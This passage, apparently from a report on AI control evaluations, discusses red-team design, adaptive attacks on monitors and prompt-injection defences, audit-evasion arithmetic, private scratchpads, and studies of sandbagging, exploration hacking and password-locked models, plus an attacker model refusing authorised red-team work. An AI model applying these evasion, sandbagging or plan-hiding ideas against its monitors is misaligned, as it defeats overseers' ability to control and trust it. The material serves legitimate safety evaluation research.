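The study doesn't justify applying that value of k to a real control evaluation, because its targets were chat models and the attacker only had to talk them into answering. A scheming model has to do harmful work while a monitor watches, often in the middle of a long technical task, and this may require different skills. Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success correlated with high scores on the social science parts of MMLU-Pro, and they concluded that developers should measure how persuasive and manipulative their models are. Persuasion might help a scheming model deal with a human reviewer,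 but would be less useful for hiding a backdoor in code.

The direction of the effect probably carries over, since a more capable model is usually better at writing code and planning as well as at persuasion. To estimate the effect's size, an evaluator could run several models of different capability against the same safeguards and fit k to the results, preferably using a measure of capability closer to the task than MMLU-Pro. This would not work if every attacker failed in every scenario, because there would be no trend to fit. Extending the curve far beyond the strongest attacker tested would also be risky, since a more capable model might discover a kind of attack that none of the others could carry out.

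### Choosing between a trusted model and a stronger one

An evaluator who wants an AI to play the attacker often has to choose between a weaker model she trusts and a stronger one she doesn't. The strongest model available may be the untrusted one whose deployment she is assessing.

The trusted model is attractive because when it fails to find an attack, it probably wasn't able to find one. But the study's results suggest that the untrusted model might well succeed where the trusted model fails, so an evaluation that relies on the trusted model alone will understate the risk. The underestimate is likely to grow if the developer keeps the same trusted attacker while deploying more capable models.

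The untrusted model may have the necessary skill, but it might underperform on purpose, so its failures are hard to interpret. An attack that defeats the safeguards in a valid test still shows that they have a weakness, whether or not the evaluator trusts the model that wrote the attack.

It therefore makes sense to use both models and count a scenario as broken if either of them breaks it. Suppose the trusted model breaks 10 of 50 scenarios and the untrusted model breaks 15, including six that the trusted model also broke. Together they break 19, or 38%, compared with 20% for the trusted model alone. The combined figure is a minimum, since the untrusted model may have held back on the other 31.

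Running both models also helps the evaluator check whether the untrusted model attacked as well as it could. If it is much more capable than the other model by other measures but does worse as an attacker, it has departed from the trend, and the evaluator should find out why before relying on its result. It may have refused, misunderstood the task or underperformed deliberately. A score in line with the trend is less informative, because the model could have held back a little and still outperformed the weaker one.

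Involving the untrusted model is risky because it may need to study the safeguards to write good attacks. If the transcripts later became part of its training data, a scheming model could use what it learned. The evaluator can reduce this risk by keeping those transcripts out of training.

### When the attacker refuses

A safety-trained model may also decline to write attacks for the same reason it declines other harmful requests. It may not recognise that the attack is part of an authorised test.

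Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes an agent, built by the security firm Dreadnode, that takes a goal from a human operator, then chooses and runs attacks. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who co-wrote the firm's paper on the agent, said it sometimes refused legitimate work because its underlying model classified the operator's goal as harmful. Leading models with strong safety training tended to refuse requests on sensitive subjects such as self-harm and chemical or biological weapons. Dreadnode therefore used Kimi 2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to test Meta's Llama Scout. In about three hours, one operator ran 674 attacks covering 68 goals, with a success rate of 85%.

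Some models refused, so Dreadnode ran the test with an attacker it had chosen partly for its willingness. If the models that refused were more capable, the result may understate what they could have done. The 85% could also be too high, because Kimi 2.5 both wrote and judged the attacks, and a model may score its own work too generously. Help Net Security reports no formal comparison with human experts, but Dheekonda said that skilled people still did better at some things, including "novel exploit chains" and new kinds of attack with little history.

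Refusals can badly distort a success rate if the evaluator counts them as failures. Suppose an attacker refuses to take part in 40 of 50 scenarios and succeeds in eight of the other ten. Its success rate is 16% overall but 80% in the scenarios it attempted. Neither figure shows how often a willing version of the model would succeed. That rate could be anywhere from 16%, if it failed in all 40 refused scenarios, to 96%, if it succeeded in all of them. The 80% figure is a fair estimate only if the refused scenarios are no harder than the ones it attempted. Evaluators should report refusals separately so that readers can see how much the result depends on them.

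It is better to remove the refusals before the test, as Panfilov and colleagues did. A developer can do this for its own models, and outsiders can do it for models with public weights, but they usually need the developer's help with a closed model. Further training can damage a model's other abilities, so the evaluator should compare its benchmark scores before and after. The evaluator should also read some of the model's attacks, since a model that no longer refuses outright may still produce weaker attacks than it could.

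## Telling the red team how the defence works and letting it plan in private

A capable and willing attacker may still fail because it has to guess how the defence works. An evaluator can correct this without a better model or more people by giving the red team two affordances: a description of the defence, and a scratchpad where it can write plans that the defence cannot read.

### Assuming that the enemy knows the system

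The reason for describing the defence to the red team comes from cryptography. In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains it. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened the rule to "the enemy knows the system". Only the key, a short piece of information that unlocks the messages, has to stay secret. An army can quickly replace a stolen key, but replacing a whole cipher is hard, and someone who builds or uses the cipher will probably leak its design eventually.

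In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) applied this rule to defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, to make a machine learning model get them wrong. They recommend that anyone testing a defence assume the attacker knows exactly how it works. The defender may keep a small amount of information secret if she can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions, but a single random number added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can work it out by comparing the actual output with the expected one.

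Researchers call an attack that uses this knowledge an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack built with knowledge of the finished defence and limited only by the agreed rules about what the attacker can do. If the defender changes the defence, the attacker has to take the new version into account. A control evaluator who adjusts a monitor after a test should therefore give the red team an updated description before testing it again.

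### Defences that failed against attacks designed for them

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen defences that had appeared at leading machine learning conferences. Twelve protected image classifiers and one protected a speech recogniser. Almost all the papers that proposed these defences included adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues still got past every defence.

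One of the image classifiers used a defence called k-Winners Take All and still labelled 50.0% of images correctly when its designers attacked it. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16%. They also reduced the accuracy of another classifier, based on error-correcting codes, from 57% to less than 5%. Both classifiers sorted images into ten categories, so random guessing would have scored about 10%. The attacker could change each pixel by only about 3% of its range.

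These results are old, and the attackers had advantages that a scheming model would probably lack. They could inspect the classifier's internal workings and try thousands of small changes without any penalty for failing. The accuracy figures therefore do not carry over to control evaluations. The more relevant finding is that the designers knew their defences better than anyone but were still much worse at breaking them than outsiders were. A developer that tests its own safeguards could easily miss attacks in the same way.

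Something similar later happened with defences for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attack success rate was above 90% for most of the defences, although most of the papers that introduced them had reported rates near zero. The researchers chose the method they thought would work best against each defence.

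Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because each defence required its own careful analysis. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a tool that automated part of the process by combining techniques from earlier attacks. On 24 defences, the tool performed about as well as the leading standard tool or better, and for ten models it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples. Language models make automation easier because they can read a description written for people. For some of the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*, the researchers gave the attacking model the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence.

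### How much a description helps

To measure how much a description of the defence helps an attacker, an evaluator should change only what the attacker knows. The before-and-after figures for the two image classifiers don't isolate this effect, because both groups of attackers knew how the defences worked, but two other results come closer.

The first comes from Mixup Inference, another of the thirteen defences, which blends each image with other images before classifying it. Its authors attacked it both with and without taking the defence into account, and Tramèr and colleagues then designed a better attack:

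| Defence | Attack | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No Mixup | Standard attack | 42.5% |
| Mixup | Authors' attack, ignoring the defence | 63.4% |
| Mixup | Authors' attack, using knowledge of the defence | About 57% |
| Mixup | Attack by Tramèr and colleagues, using knowledge of the defence | 43.9% |

Mixup seemed to preserve about 21 percentage points of accuracy. Its developers used their knowledge of the defence to remove about six of those points, and more skilful attackers removed another 13, leaving almost no benefit.

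The formula for the share of the gap closed can be applied here by counting every misclassified image as a success. The authors' success rate was 36.6% without using their knowledge (U) and about 43% with it (A). The best possible attacker would reach at least the 56.1% that Tramèr and colleagues achieved (T). Knowledge therefore closed at most

(43 − 36.6) / (56.1 − 36.6) ≈ 33%

of the gap between the authors' uninformed attack and the best possible one.

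The other result concerns MELON, a defence against prompt injection that depends partly on the attacker not knowing how it checks for attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, an automated search succeeded in 76% of cases without any knowledge of MELON and in 95% after the researchers gave it full details. If the real adversary would do at least as well as the informed search, the description closed at least

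(95 − 76) / (100 − 76) ≈ 79%

of the gap.

One reason for the difference is probably that the search was already good at attacking and could use what it learned, whereas Mixup Inference evaluated its defence with full knowledge of how it worked but used that knowledge badly. A description is also likely to help an attacker more against a defence that relies on secrecy, as MELON does, than against one that would work just as well if everyone knew about it. Each result comes from a single defence, so an evaluator can't assume that a description of her own monitor would close a third of the gap, or four fifths. She can find out what the description adds by running the same attacker with and without it.

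### A private place to plan

A model that has learned how the defence works still has to decide whether and how to attack. Suppose it can think of four attacks, with a 5%, 10%, 15% and 50% chance of success. If it tries the first one it thinks of, and each is equally likely to come first, it will succeed 20% of the time. If it can work through all four and recognise the best, it will succeed 50% of the time. It may also decide that none is good enough and wait for a better opportunity, which matters when a single detected attempt would end the deployment.

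Language models do much of this kind of work in writing. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports how many steps of a simple task models could complete in one turn, with and without written reasoning. At each step, the model had to retrieve some information and combine it with other information. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 (about 670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about one trillion) failed when a turn required more than six steps. With it, models completed significantly more.

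The steps were easy, so the models probably failed because there were too many to keep track of. An attack on a large software project could easily involve more than six interdependent decisions, and a model might struggle to plan the attack on the spot without writing anything down. But these were 2025 models that had not been trained to reason at length before answering, and newer models may manage more steps unaided. A model could also use a plan it had learned earlier, which would require much less reasoning.

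The experiment compared written reasoning with no written reasoning, so it didn't measure the benefit of the privacy that a scratchpad offers. Many deployed models can already reason in writing, but a monitor may read what they write. A scheming model that may be monitored can plan openly and risk detection, write something that doesn't reveal its plan, or write nothing and plan as well as it can. Because it can always write nothing, it should do at least as well as a model that can't write. Privacy therefore helps it no more than going from no written reasoning to private reasoning would, and may help much less.

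An evaluator can measure how much private planning helps an attacker by running the same attacker with a private scratchpad, with reasoning that the monitor reads, and with no written reasoning. If privacy makes no difference to the success rate, she doesn't need to worry about whether the scratchpad is realistic. If it makes a large difference, the deployment depends on the monitor being able to read the model's reasoning.

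If the real deployment includes a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, giving the red team a private scratchpad takes that safeguard out of the test. This is sensible if she doubts that a scheming model would write down its real plans. Otherwise, the result will understate how well the whole set of safeguards works.

### Why extra knowledge may not be enough

Evaluators usually justify these affordances with a conservative argument. An attacker can ignore information it doesn't need, so it should do at least as well with the information as without it. A defence that holds against an attacker who knows more than the real one should therefore hold against the real one too. Carlini and colleagues reason this way when they write that resisting a fully informed attacker implies resisting a less informed one, but not the reverse.

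The argument assumes that the attackers are equally skilled. Let V(K, S) be the highest success rate available to an attacker with knowledge K and skill S. More knowledge or more skill can only increase V or leave it the same. This guarantees that

V(K of red team, S of red team) ≥ V(K of real model, S of real model)

when the red team has at least as much knowledge and at least as much skill as the real model. If the red team knows more but is less skilled, its success rate could be higher or lower than the real model's.

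In the MELON result, describing the defence raised the search's odds of success from 76:24 to 95:5, a factor of six. The same factor would take a red team from a 1% success rate to about 6%. In the earlier example based on Panfilov and colleagues' equation, a more capable model reached about 12% against the same safeguards without any description. To match that, the description would have had to multiply the red team's odds by about 14. These factors come from unrelated tests and don't predict the result of a control evaluation, but they show that an informed red team can easily remain weaker than an uninformed but more capable model.

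*The Attacker Moves Second* included a human competition with more than 500 participants, whom the organisers didn't tell that any defences might be in place. The paper compares their results with those of an automated search, which received extra information about some of the defences, including the scores that filters gave its attempts. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the search attacked. The search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

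This comparison favoured the humans, because it pooled the efforts of many people but gave the search only one run per scenario. Of the only three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best broke 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The search was therefore about as good as a strong individual, and its extra information did not make up for the variety of ideas in a large group. It tried many techniques, but the researchers noticed none that was completely new. GPT-Red later did much better than people in OpenAI's contest, so this 2025 result is weak evidence of how the best AI attackers now compare with humans.

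The real model may also know more than the evaluator expects. It may have learned from published papers on monitoring and AI control during training, and it may notice which of its actions the safeguards block. If it has worked out most of the defence, a description only gives the red team similar knowledge, with no advantage to offset its lack of skill. The evaluator can't find out what the model knows by asking it, because a scheming model would have a reason to hide its knowledge.

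Extra knowledge can even make an attack worse if the attacker uses it badly. The paper that introduced ME-Net, another of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, tested it against two attacks designed especially for it. Both did significantly worse than a more standard attack in the same paper. Carlini and colleagues treat a result like this as a warning that something is wrong with the attack, because an attacker with more information should never do worse than one with less.

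A control evaluator can use the same check. If her red team does no better with the description than without it, the description may have been useless, or the team may not have understood it. She can learn more by giving the team a deliberately weakened version of the safeguards, as Carlini and colleagues recommend for new attacks. A red team that knows about the weakness and still can't exploit it is probably too weak for its failures against the real safeguards to be good evidence that they work.

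### The cost of giving the red team too much

Evaluators also have to limit what the red team can do. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker without limits could alter the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and no defence against altered images would prevent that. Similarly, a control evaluation would be pointless if the red team could rewrite the monitor.

Less extreme affordances can also make an adequate defence fail. Suppose a developer audits a random 20% of an agent's actions and the auditors recognise every harmful action they see. An attack that requires ten harmful actions will escape the audit with a probability of

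0.8^10 ≈ 11%.

The red team should know that auditors check a random 20% of actions, because the deployed model might find that out. If the red team also knew which actions they would check, it could avoid them and escape detection every time. The measured success rate would rise from 11% to 100%, although the real model couldn't get this information if the developer chose which actions to check after the model had acted. These choices are like a cryptographic key, since the developer can draw new ones at any time and the model can't predict them.

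A developer that believes the 100% figure may add safeguards that make the model less useful. *The Attacker Moves Second* shows how large that loss can be with stricter filters. Without any defence, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary tasks, and the automated search succeeded against it in every case. With a filter called PIGuard, the search's success rate fell to 71%, but the agent completed only 39% of its tasks. A monitor that sends suspicious actions to a person for review would have different drawbacks, mainly staff time and delays, but the developer still shouldn't have to accept them because of an attack that could never happen. The overestimate gets worse if the evaluator then adds a safety margin for the same weakness that the affordance was meant to offset.

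### Choosing affordances for a coding agent

To avoid giving the red team too little or too much, an evaluator can ask what the deployed model could plausibly learn. Suppose a company wants to use an AI agent to work on its software. The agent can't open certain files, an AI monitor gives each of its actions a suspicion score, and a person reviews every action above a certain score as well as a random sample of the others. The monitor also reads the agent's written reasoning. The evaluator might decide as follows:

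| Information or ability | Could the deployed agent get it? | Give it to the red team? |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that a monitor reviews its actions | Yes, from published research | Yes |
| The list of files it can't open | Yes, by trying to open them | Yes |
| The monitor's instructions | Perhaps, if the company keeps them with its other code | Yes, unless the company can show that the agent has no access to them |
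| The score that triggers a review | Perhaps, if the agent can tell when a review takes place | Yes, unless reviews are invisible to the agent |
| The actions in the random sample | No, because the company chooses them afterwards | No |
| The monitor's score for an action before the agent takes it | Probably not | Only in a separate test |
| A private scratchpad | Only if it can write somewhere the monitor doesn't look | Only in a separate test |

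The monitor's instructions are a difficult case because a coding agent might come across them while working. The company could move them out of the agent's reach, but it would also have to check old copies and documentation. If it isn't sure it has found them all, the evaluator should assume that the agent has read them. The company could also write new instructions after a leak, but these would be a poor secret to rely on because they would probably resemble the old ones and the company would have to test the monitor again.

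Seeing the monitor's scores in advance would let the red team practise, much as GPT-Red did by querying its targets. The evaluator should test this access separately to see how much of the result depends on the practice. She might also run a separate test with the private scratchpad, in case the agent can plan without writing down its real intentions.

Suppose the red team breaks two of 50 scenarios (4%) with the affordances in the main test, and seven (14%) after practising against the monitor. If the evaluator suspects that the red team is less skilled than the agent, she should give more weight to the 14%, although the agent might do even better.

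Now suppose she also tells the red team which actions will be in the random sample, and it breaks 30 scenarios. Carlini and colleagues see value in attacks that go beyond a defence's stated assumptions, but they don't count them as breaking the defence. By that standard, the 60% success rate isn't an estimate of the danger from the deployed agent, but it does give the company a good reason to ensure the agent can never see or influence the choice of sample.

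## Drawing out hidden capability: locked models, sandbagging tests and changes to the weights

A description of the safeguards and a private place to plan help an attacker only if it uses its full ability, and an evaluator who relies on prompting can't be sure that it does. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing one. A model exhibits a capability if it performs well on typical versions of a task. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it perform well. A prompt that supplies the skill itself, such as one that contains a whole French-English dictionary for a translation task, doesn't count. If nobody knows the right prompt, the capability stays hidden, because there are far too many possible prompts to try them all.

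In a control evaluation, the attack success rate doesn't reflect any skill that the attacking model fails to show. This is a particular problem when the attacker is the suspect model, which may be sandbagging.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how the institute tries to get better performance from a model. Its researchers use prompts that break a task into steps, provide tools, generate several answers and keep the best, or have copies of the model criticise one another. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance by about as much as using five to twenty times the training compute. The protocol asks researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study and report failures as well as successes. These practices make a weak result stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability, but the techniques leave the model's weights unchanged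 and still depend on the model not sandbagging.

An evaluator who can change the weights can train the model to do the task. Researchers have tested how well this works by hiding known skills in models and trying to recover them, which gives them a known value for T in the formula for the share of the gap closed.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned (further trained) these locked models on correct answers to prompts without the password.

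The number of examples needed depended on the task. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one correct solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a model learns much less from a one-letter answer than from a full solution. Examples from one subject also unlocked other subjects, even when each had its own password. But examples from a field outside the locking data did little to unlock the fields inside it.

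Poor examples limited how much performance the locked models recovered. With solutions written by Llama 7B, a weaker model, they did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their full performance, however many examples they received. Models that had to explain mistakes in code also never reached their full performance, probably because they couldn't imitate the reference explanations well.

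These locks were shallow because the researchers had added them to finished models. When they trained very small models with the lock in place from the start, unlocking took two to four times as much data. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes later work by Hofstätter and colleagues, who used a training method called circuit breaking to make locks more robust. Steering the locked model by adjusting its internal activations then failed, but fine-tuning still recovered the hidden skill.

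### Locks that resist reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on examples requires someone who can write good examples. If an evaluator can only check whether an answer is correct, she can use reinforcement learning instead. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of the hidden performance this way on coding tasks, but only when the locked model's initial answers were good enough. The method worked less well in maths, where the locked model had learned to imitate a model that could solve very few problems.

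A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and the training program reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce. Suppose each group has eight attempts. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will have at least one success in

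1 − 0.9^8 ≈ 57%

of the groups. If it succeeds only 0.1% of the time, the figure is

1 − 0.999^8 ≈ 0.8%,

so more than 99% of the groups teach it nothing.

A scheming model could take advantage of this by avoiding the actions it doesn't want training to reinforce. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) is named after this behaviour, which it defines as strategically altering exploration during reinforcement learning to influence the result. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, to underperform in particular ways. One version normally passed about 65% of tests on coding problems, but only about 20% when the prompt contained a sign of a safety evaluation.

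Reinforcement learning improved a weakly locked version of this coding model, but the strongly locked version barely changed. In a separate experiment on biology questions, a locked model became less accurate during training even though the training rewarded accuracy. It improved normally on questions that lacked the sign of an evaluation, so the training method worked.

Jang and colleagues then tried fine-tuning on examples. The biology model recovered after ten training steps, and even the strongly locked coding model recovered after about 100. A smaller model with four billion parameters wrote the coding examples, and the researchers filtered out poor solutions. This is encouraging for evaluators who have only a weaker trusted model to write demonstrations, as long as they can tell which ones are good.

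The researchers had taught their models how to underperform, so these results don't show that a model would work out how to do this by itself. When they gave unmodified frontier models enough information about their training, some reasoned explicitly about suppressing exploration. Jang and colleagues concluded that these models mainly lacked a tendency to act on such plans, rather than the ability to make them.

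### An auditing game with real uncertainty

All these researchers knew which models had a hidden skill. Taylor and colleagues, from UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, organised a game to see what evaluators could do without that knowledge. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of similar size had to identify which ones were sandbagging and on which tasks.

Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B that imitated a weaker Llama model. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, Oak only on hacking challenges that involved tools. The other three models did not sandbag. The red team had given two of them odd behaviors, such as switching languages while reasoning, and had padded the third, a small model, to make it look larger.

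In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers for detecting signs of deception in a model's internal activations. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 demonstrations. The table gives the blue team's estimated probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | True status | Estimate before training access | Estimate with training access |
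|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging broadly | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while coin flips would have averaged 2.5. It missed one of the two sandbaggers in each phase, and it wrongly accused all three honest models in the first phase and two of them in the second. At the end of the first phase it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was a sandbagger. The blue team's stated confidence may be exaggerated, because to win it had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging.

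Reading transcripts failed because Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weaker model, while the honest models' odd habits looked suspicious. Prompting was also misleading, since seemingly irrelevant prompts sometimes improved honest models as much as they improved sandbagging ones. The probes did point to Cedar, but they also reacted to harmless habits in other models, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

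Training worked much better. For each task, the blue team fine-tuned the model repeatedly on one correct demonstration and kept the version that scored highest. This recovered all of Cedar's hidden performance on the tasks the team tried. The blue team ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking challenges. Taylor and colleagues did so after the game, and Oak improved by about 35 percentage points.

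The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so training recovered more than the red team had hidden, presumably because it also taught the model something or corrected an ordinary weakness. Keeping the highest-scoring version would have raised the result a little further. Honest models improved too. One of them, Baobab, gained ten points on a set of difficult science questions, and the blue team still thought it was sandbagging on them.

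Training is therefore an unreliable test for sandbagging, but it is still useful for building an attacker because a control evaluator doesn't have to know why the model was underperforming. Even if training makes the model more capable than the original, it can still be used as an attacker to set an upper bound on what the original could do.

A single science demonstration raised Cedar's score on the hacking challenges by 17 points, but training Oak on one task barely improved it on others. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't improve either of them. A control evaluator who removes refusals from an attacker, as Panfilov and colleagues did, therefore shouldn't assume that this also removes sandbagging.

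The game was too small to give reliable error rates. It involved one blue team and ten models, including those in an easier practice round. Both sandbaggers in the final round came from the same original model.

### Changing the weights to predict attacks through prompts

Evaluators can also use access to the weights to estimate what someone without it could achieve. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compare this with testing a building under heavier loads than it will carry in use. If someone who can change the model fails to bring out a dangerous skill, someone who can only write prompts will probably fail too.

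They tested this on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B trained with other researchers' methods to forget hazardous biological knowledge. They tried five input attacks, which change only the text the model reads, and six tampering attacks. Two of the tampering attacks altered the model's internal activations, one removed some of its weights and three fine-tuned it.

The original model answered 70% of the biology questions correctly, and random guessing would score 25%. With 70% as T, the published scores give the share of the lost performance that each kind of attack recovered. The table shows four of the eight unlearning methods:

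| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Share recovered by input attack | Share recovered by tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 18% | 70% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 30% | 102% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 5% | 91% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 2% | 19% |

Across all eight methods, input attacks recovered between 2% and 30% of the lost performance. Tampering recovered at least 70% for every method except TAR. TAR's resistance isn't very reassuring, because its models had also lost much of their ability to write fluently.

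These percentages probably overstate how much knowledge was still in the models. Some of the fine-tuning used biology papers, so the models may have learned part of the apparently recovered knowledge from those papers. They can't have learned much this way, because the fine-tuning used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps, but the possibility makes T less certain than it is for a password-locked model.

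The main evidence for a conservative estimate is that the better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. UK AISI then provided a private attack that most of the researchers had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. On the other five, or about 8%, an evaluator who treated the fine-tuning result as an upper bound would have underestimated the unseen attack.

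Even 60 out of 65 may be less conclusive than it sounds, because 64 of the models were checkpoints from eight training runs, eight from each, and models from the same run probably have similar weaknesses.

Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering could predict which models would be vulnerable to input attacks. The results of altering activations, removing weights and fine-tuning on unrelated text all correlated with the success of input attacks. When the researchers used four other attacks to predict the worst result, their predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the outcome if all four were input attacks, and 0.83 if the four could include tampering. This raised the variation explained from about 59% to about 69%.

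With only nine models to compare, Che and colleagues found no reliable correlation between the success of tampering and that of their five input-based jailbreaks, although fine-tuning still tended to do better than those jailbreaks. Tampering success did correlate well with the success of a private jailbreaking method from Haize Labs. All the models came from Llama-3-8B, so the results may not hold for other families. *TamperBench* (2026) has since collected many tampering attacks and defences in one toolkit, which should make wider comparisons easier.

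### Changing a model without showing it the answer

Some methods try to disrupt sandbagging directly, without a demonstration. One adds random noise to the weights in the hope of damaging the mechanism that suppresses performance before damaging the skill. After the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues found that the best noise level raised accuracy by an average of 9% of its original value on tasks where models were sandbagging, compared with 4% on tasks where they weren't. Noise had roughly doubled accuracy in models that were only prompted to underperform.

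Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, used a more selective method. They recorded which attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text, were active together when a model tried to answer correctly and when it was instructed to underperform. They then switched off the heads whose connections within their usual group had weakened most. In all four models tested, this recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off random heads did. It lowered accuracy under honest instructions by at most 1.25 percentage points.

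This would be useful where nobody can write a good demonstration. But the method needs a recording of the model making an honest effort, and a scheming model might underperform in both conditions. The experiment also used models prompted to underperform. Since noise worked much better on such models than on password-locked ones, switching off heads may too.

### When training removes sandbagging

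Redwood Research sets out three conditions that must hold for training to remove sandbagging. A model that would underperform in the test must also be likely to underperform in training. The training signal must give the model a lower score when it holds back. Finally, the training must succeed in removing the behaviour it penalises.

Redwood Research gives a plausible reason to expect training to stop a model from sandbagging. A sandbagging model has to reason that it is being tested and should do badly. Dropping that reasoning is a simple change that improves its score, so training might remove the reasoning after a few examples, much as it removes refusals. The results with password-locked models fit this argument when the demonstrations were good.

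The training tasks may fail to provoke sandbagging because there are too few of them. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks and randomly assigns five to training and five to the test. If the model sandbags on only one of them, that task has a 50% chance of ending up in the test, where no training will have removed the behaviour. This can happen in practice, since training Oak on other tasks didn't improve its hacking.

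Redwood Research points out that such selective sandbagging leaves an isolated weakness, which is easier to notice, whereas broad underperformance gives training more chances to remove it. The auditing game partly supports this. The blue team suspected Oak of sandbagging on the right task before the team had access to training, and Cedar escaped suspicion until training exposed it.

An evaluator may also make the training tasks different from the test, to draw out existing skills without teaching the model how to do the test. But the more the tasks differ from the test, the easier it is for the model to sandbag only on the test. A control evaluator has less reason to worry about teaching the attacker, so she can usually train it on tasks very similar to the test.

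A model might also distinguish training from testing by recognising that it didn't write the text it is learning from. It could then imitate human demonstrations during training and underperform when producing its own answers. Redwood Research suggests inserting human-written passages at irregular points in the model's own text, which would make it harder for the model to tell when it can safely sandbag.

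Even with the right tasks, training can't penalise underperformance that the grader fails to recognise. This may happen if the model is more capable than the people judging it, or if its best strategy is one that no person would use. People can partly compensate by taking longer, for example by spending a week evaluating something an AI agent did in five minutes. But if a model's best work looks no better to them than its mediocre work, training may teach it to exploit their mistakes. Poor demonstrations cause a similar problem. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B stayed below their full performance.

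Exploration hacking defeats an accurate training signal because the model never produces the good attempts that the signal would reward. Redwood Research thinks simple cases may be easy to deal with by having a person suggest a strategy, tell the model to try it and check that it does. A developer could automate this by training one model to suggest strategies and another to verify that they are carried out competently. If performance is still suspiciously poor, people can write the missing actions themselves. This only works for strategies that someone can think of and check, and a scheming model might sabotage the process, so Redwood Research treats the process as a control problem in its own right.

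### How much weight access adds to a control evaluation

Fine-tuning on good demonstrations of a task has often recovered all of a hidden skill, and has sometimes raised performance above its original level. Without such demonstrations, the results range from nearly full recovery to none. Access to the weights therefore lets an evaluator recover much of a model's hidden capability when she knows what good performance looks like, but much less when she doesn't.

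Attacking a monitored system lies in between. The training signal may be fairly accurate when a program can score the attacks, but the best attack is harder to demonstrate because human experts may not know it. An evaluator could fine-tune the suspect model on successful attacks by a trusted model, then use reinforcement learning to improve on them. Greenblatt and colleagues often reached high performance faster with this combination than with reinforcement learning alone. This training won't reveal what a model could do with better tools or scaffolding, so the evaluator has to add those separately.

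Hidden skills that arise naturally may be harder to recover than the ones in these experiments. A real model's reasons for underperforming may depend on its situation in more complicated ways than a password lock, which can be a simple rule. The researchers had also usually trained the model to do the task well just before locking it, which may have made the skill easier to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues also note that their locked models learned to attempt the task, however badly, which gave reinforcement learning something to build on. A real scheming model might not attempt the task at all, and it might change its strategy when it noticed attempts to elicit its abilities.

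Natural sandbagging could also be easier to deal with. A real model may have to reason about when and how to underperform, and a monitor could read that reasoning. Taylor and colleagues' locked models did not need to reason about this, because training had built the behaviour in. Redwood Research also expects training to remove sandbagging whatever its mechanism, and suggests testing this on several kinds of artificial sandbagger.

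A control evaluator can run such a test on the skill she cares about. Suppose a trusted model breaks 40% of scenarios when it plays the attacker. The evaluator has a colleague lock it so that it breaks only 5%, then applies her usual elicitation methods without the password. If the model now breaks 26%, those methods recovered

(26 − 5) / (40 − 5) = 60%

of the hidden skill. A suspect model could do better or worse at hiding its abilities than this lock did. But an evaluator who recovers only 60% of a skill that she knows is there has little reason to assume that she recovers all of it from a model that may be scheming.

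## Giving the red team more compute: token budgets and the cost of finding a failure

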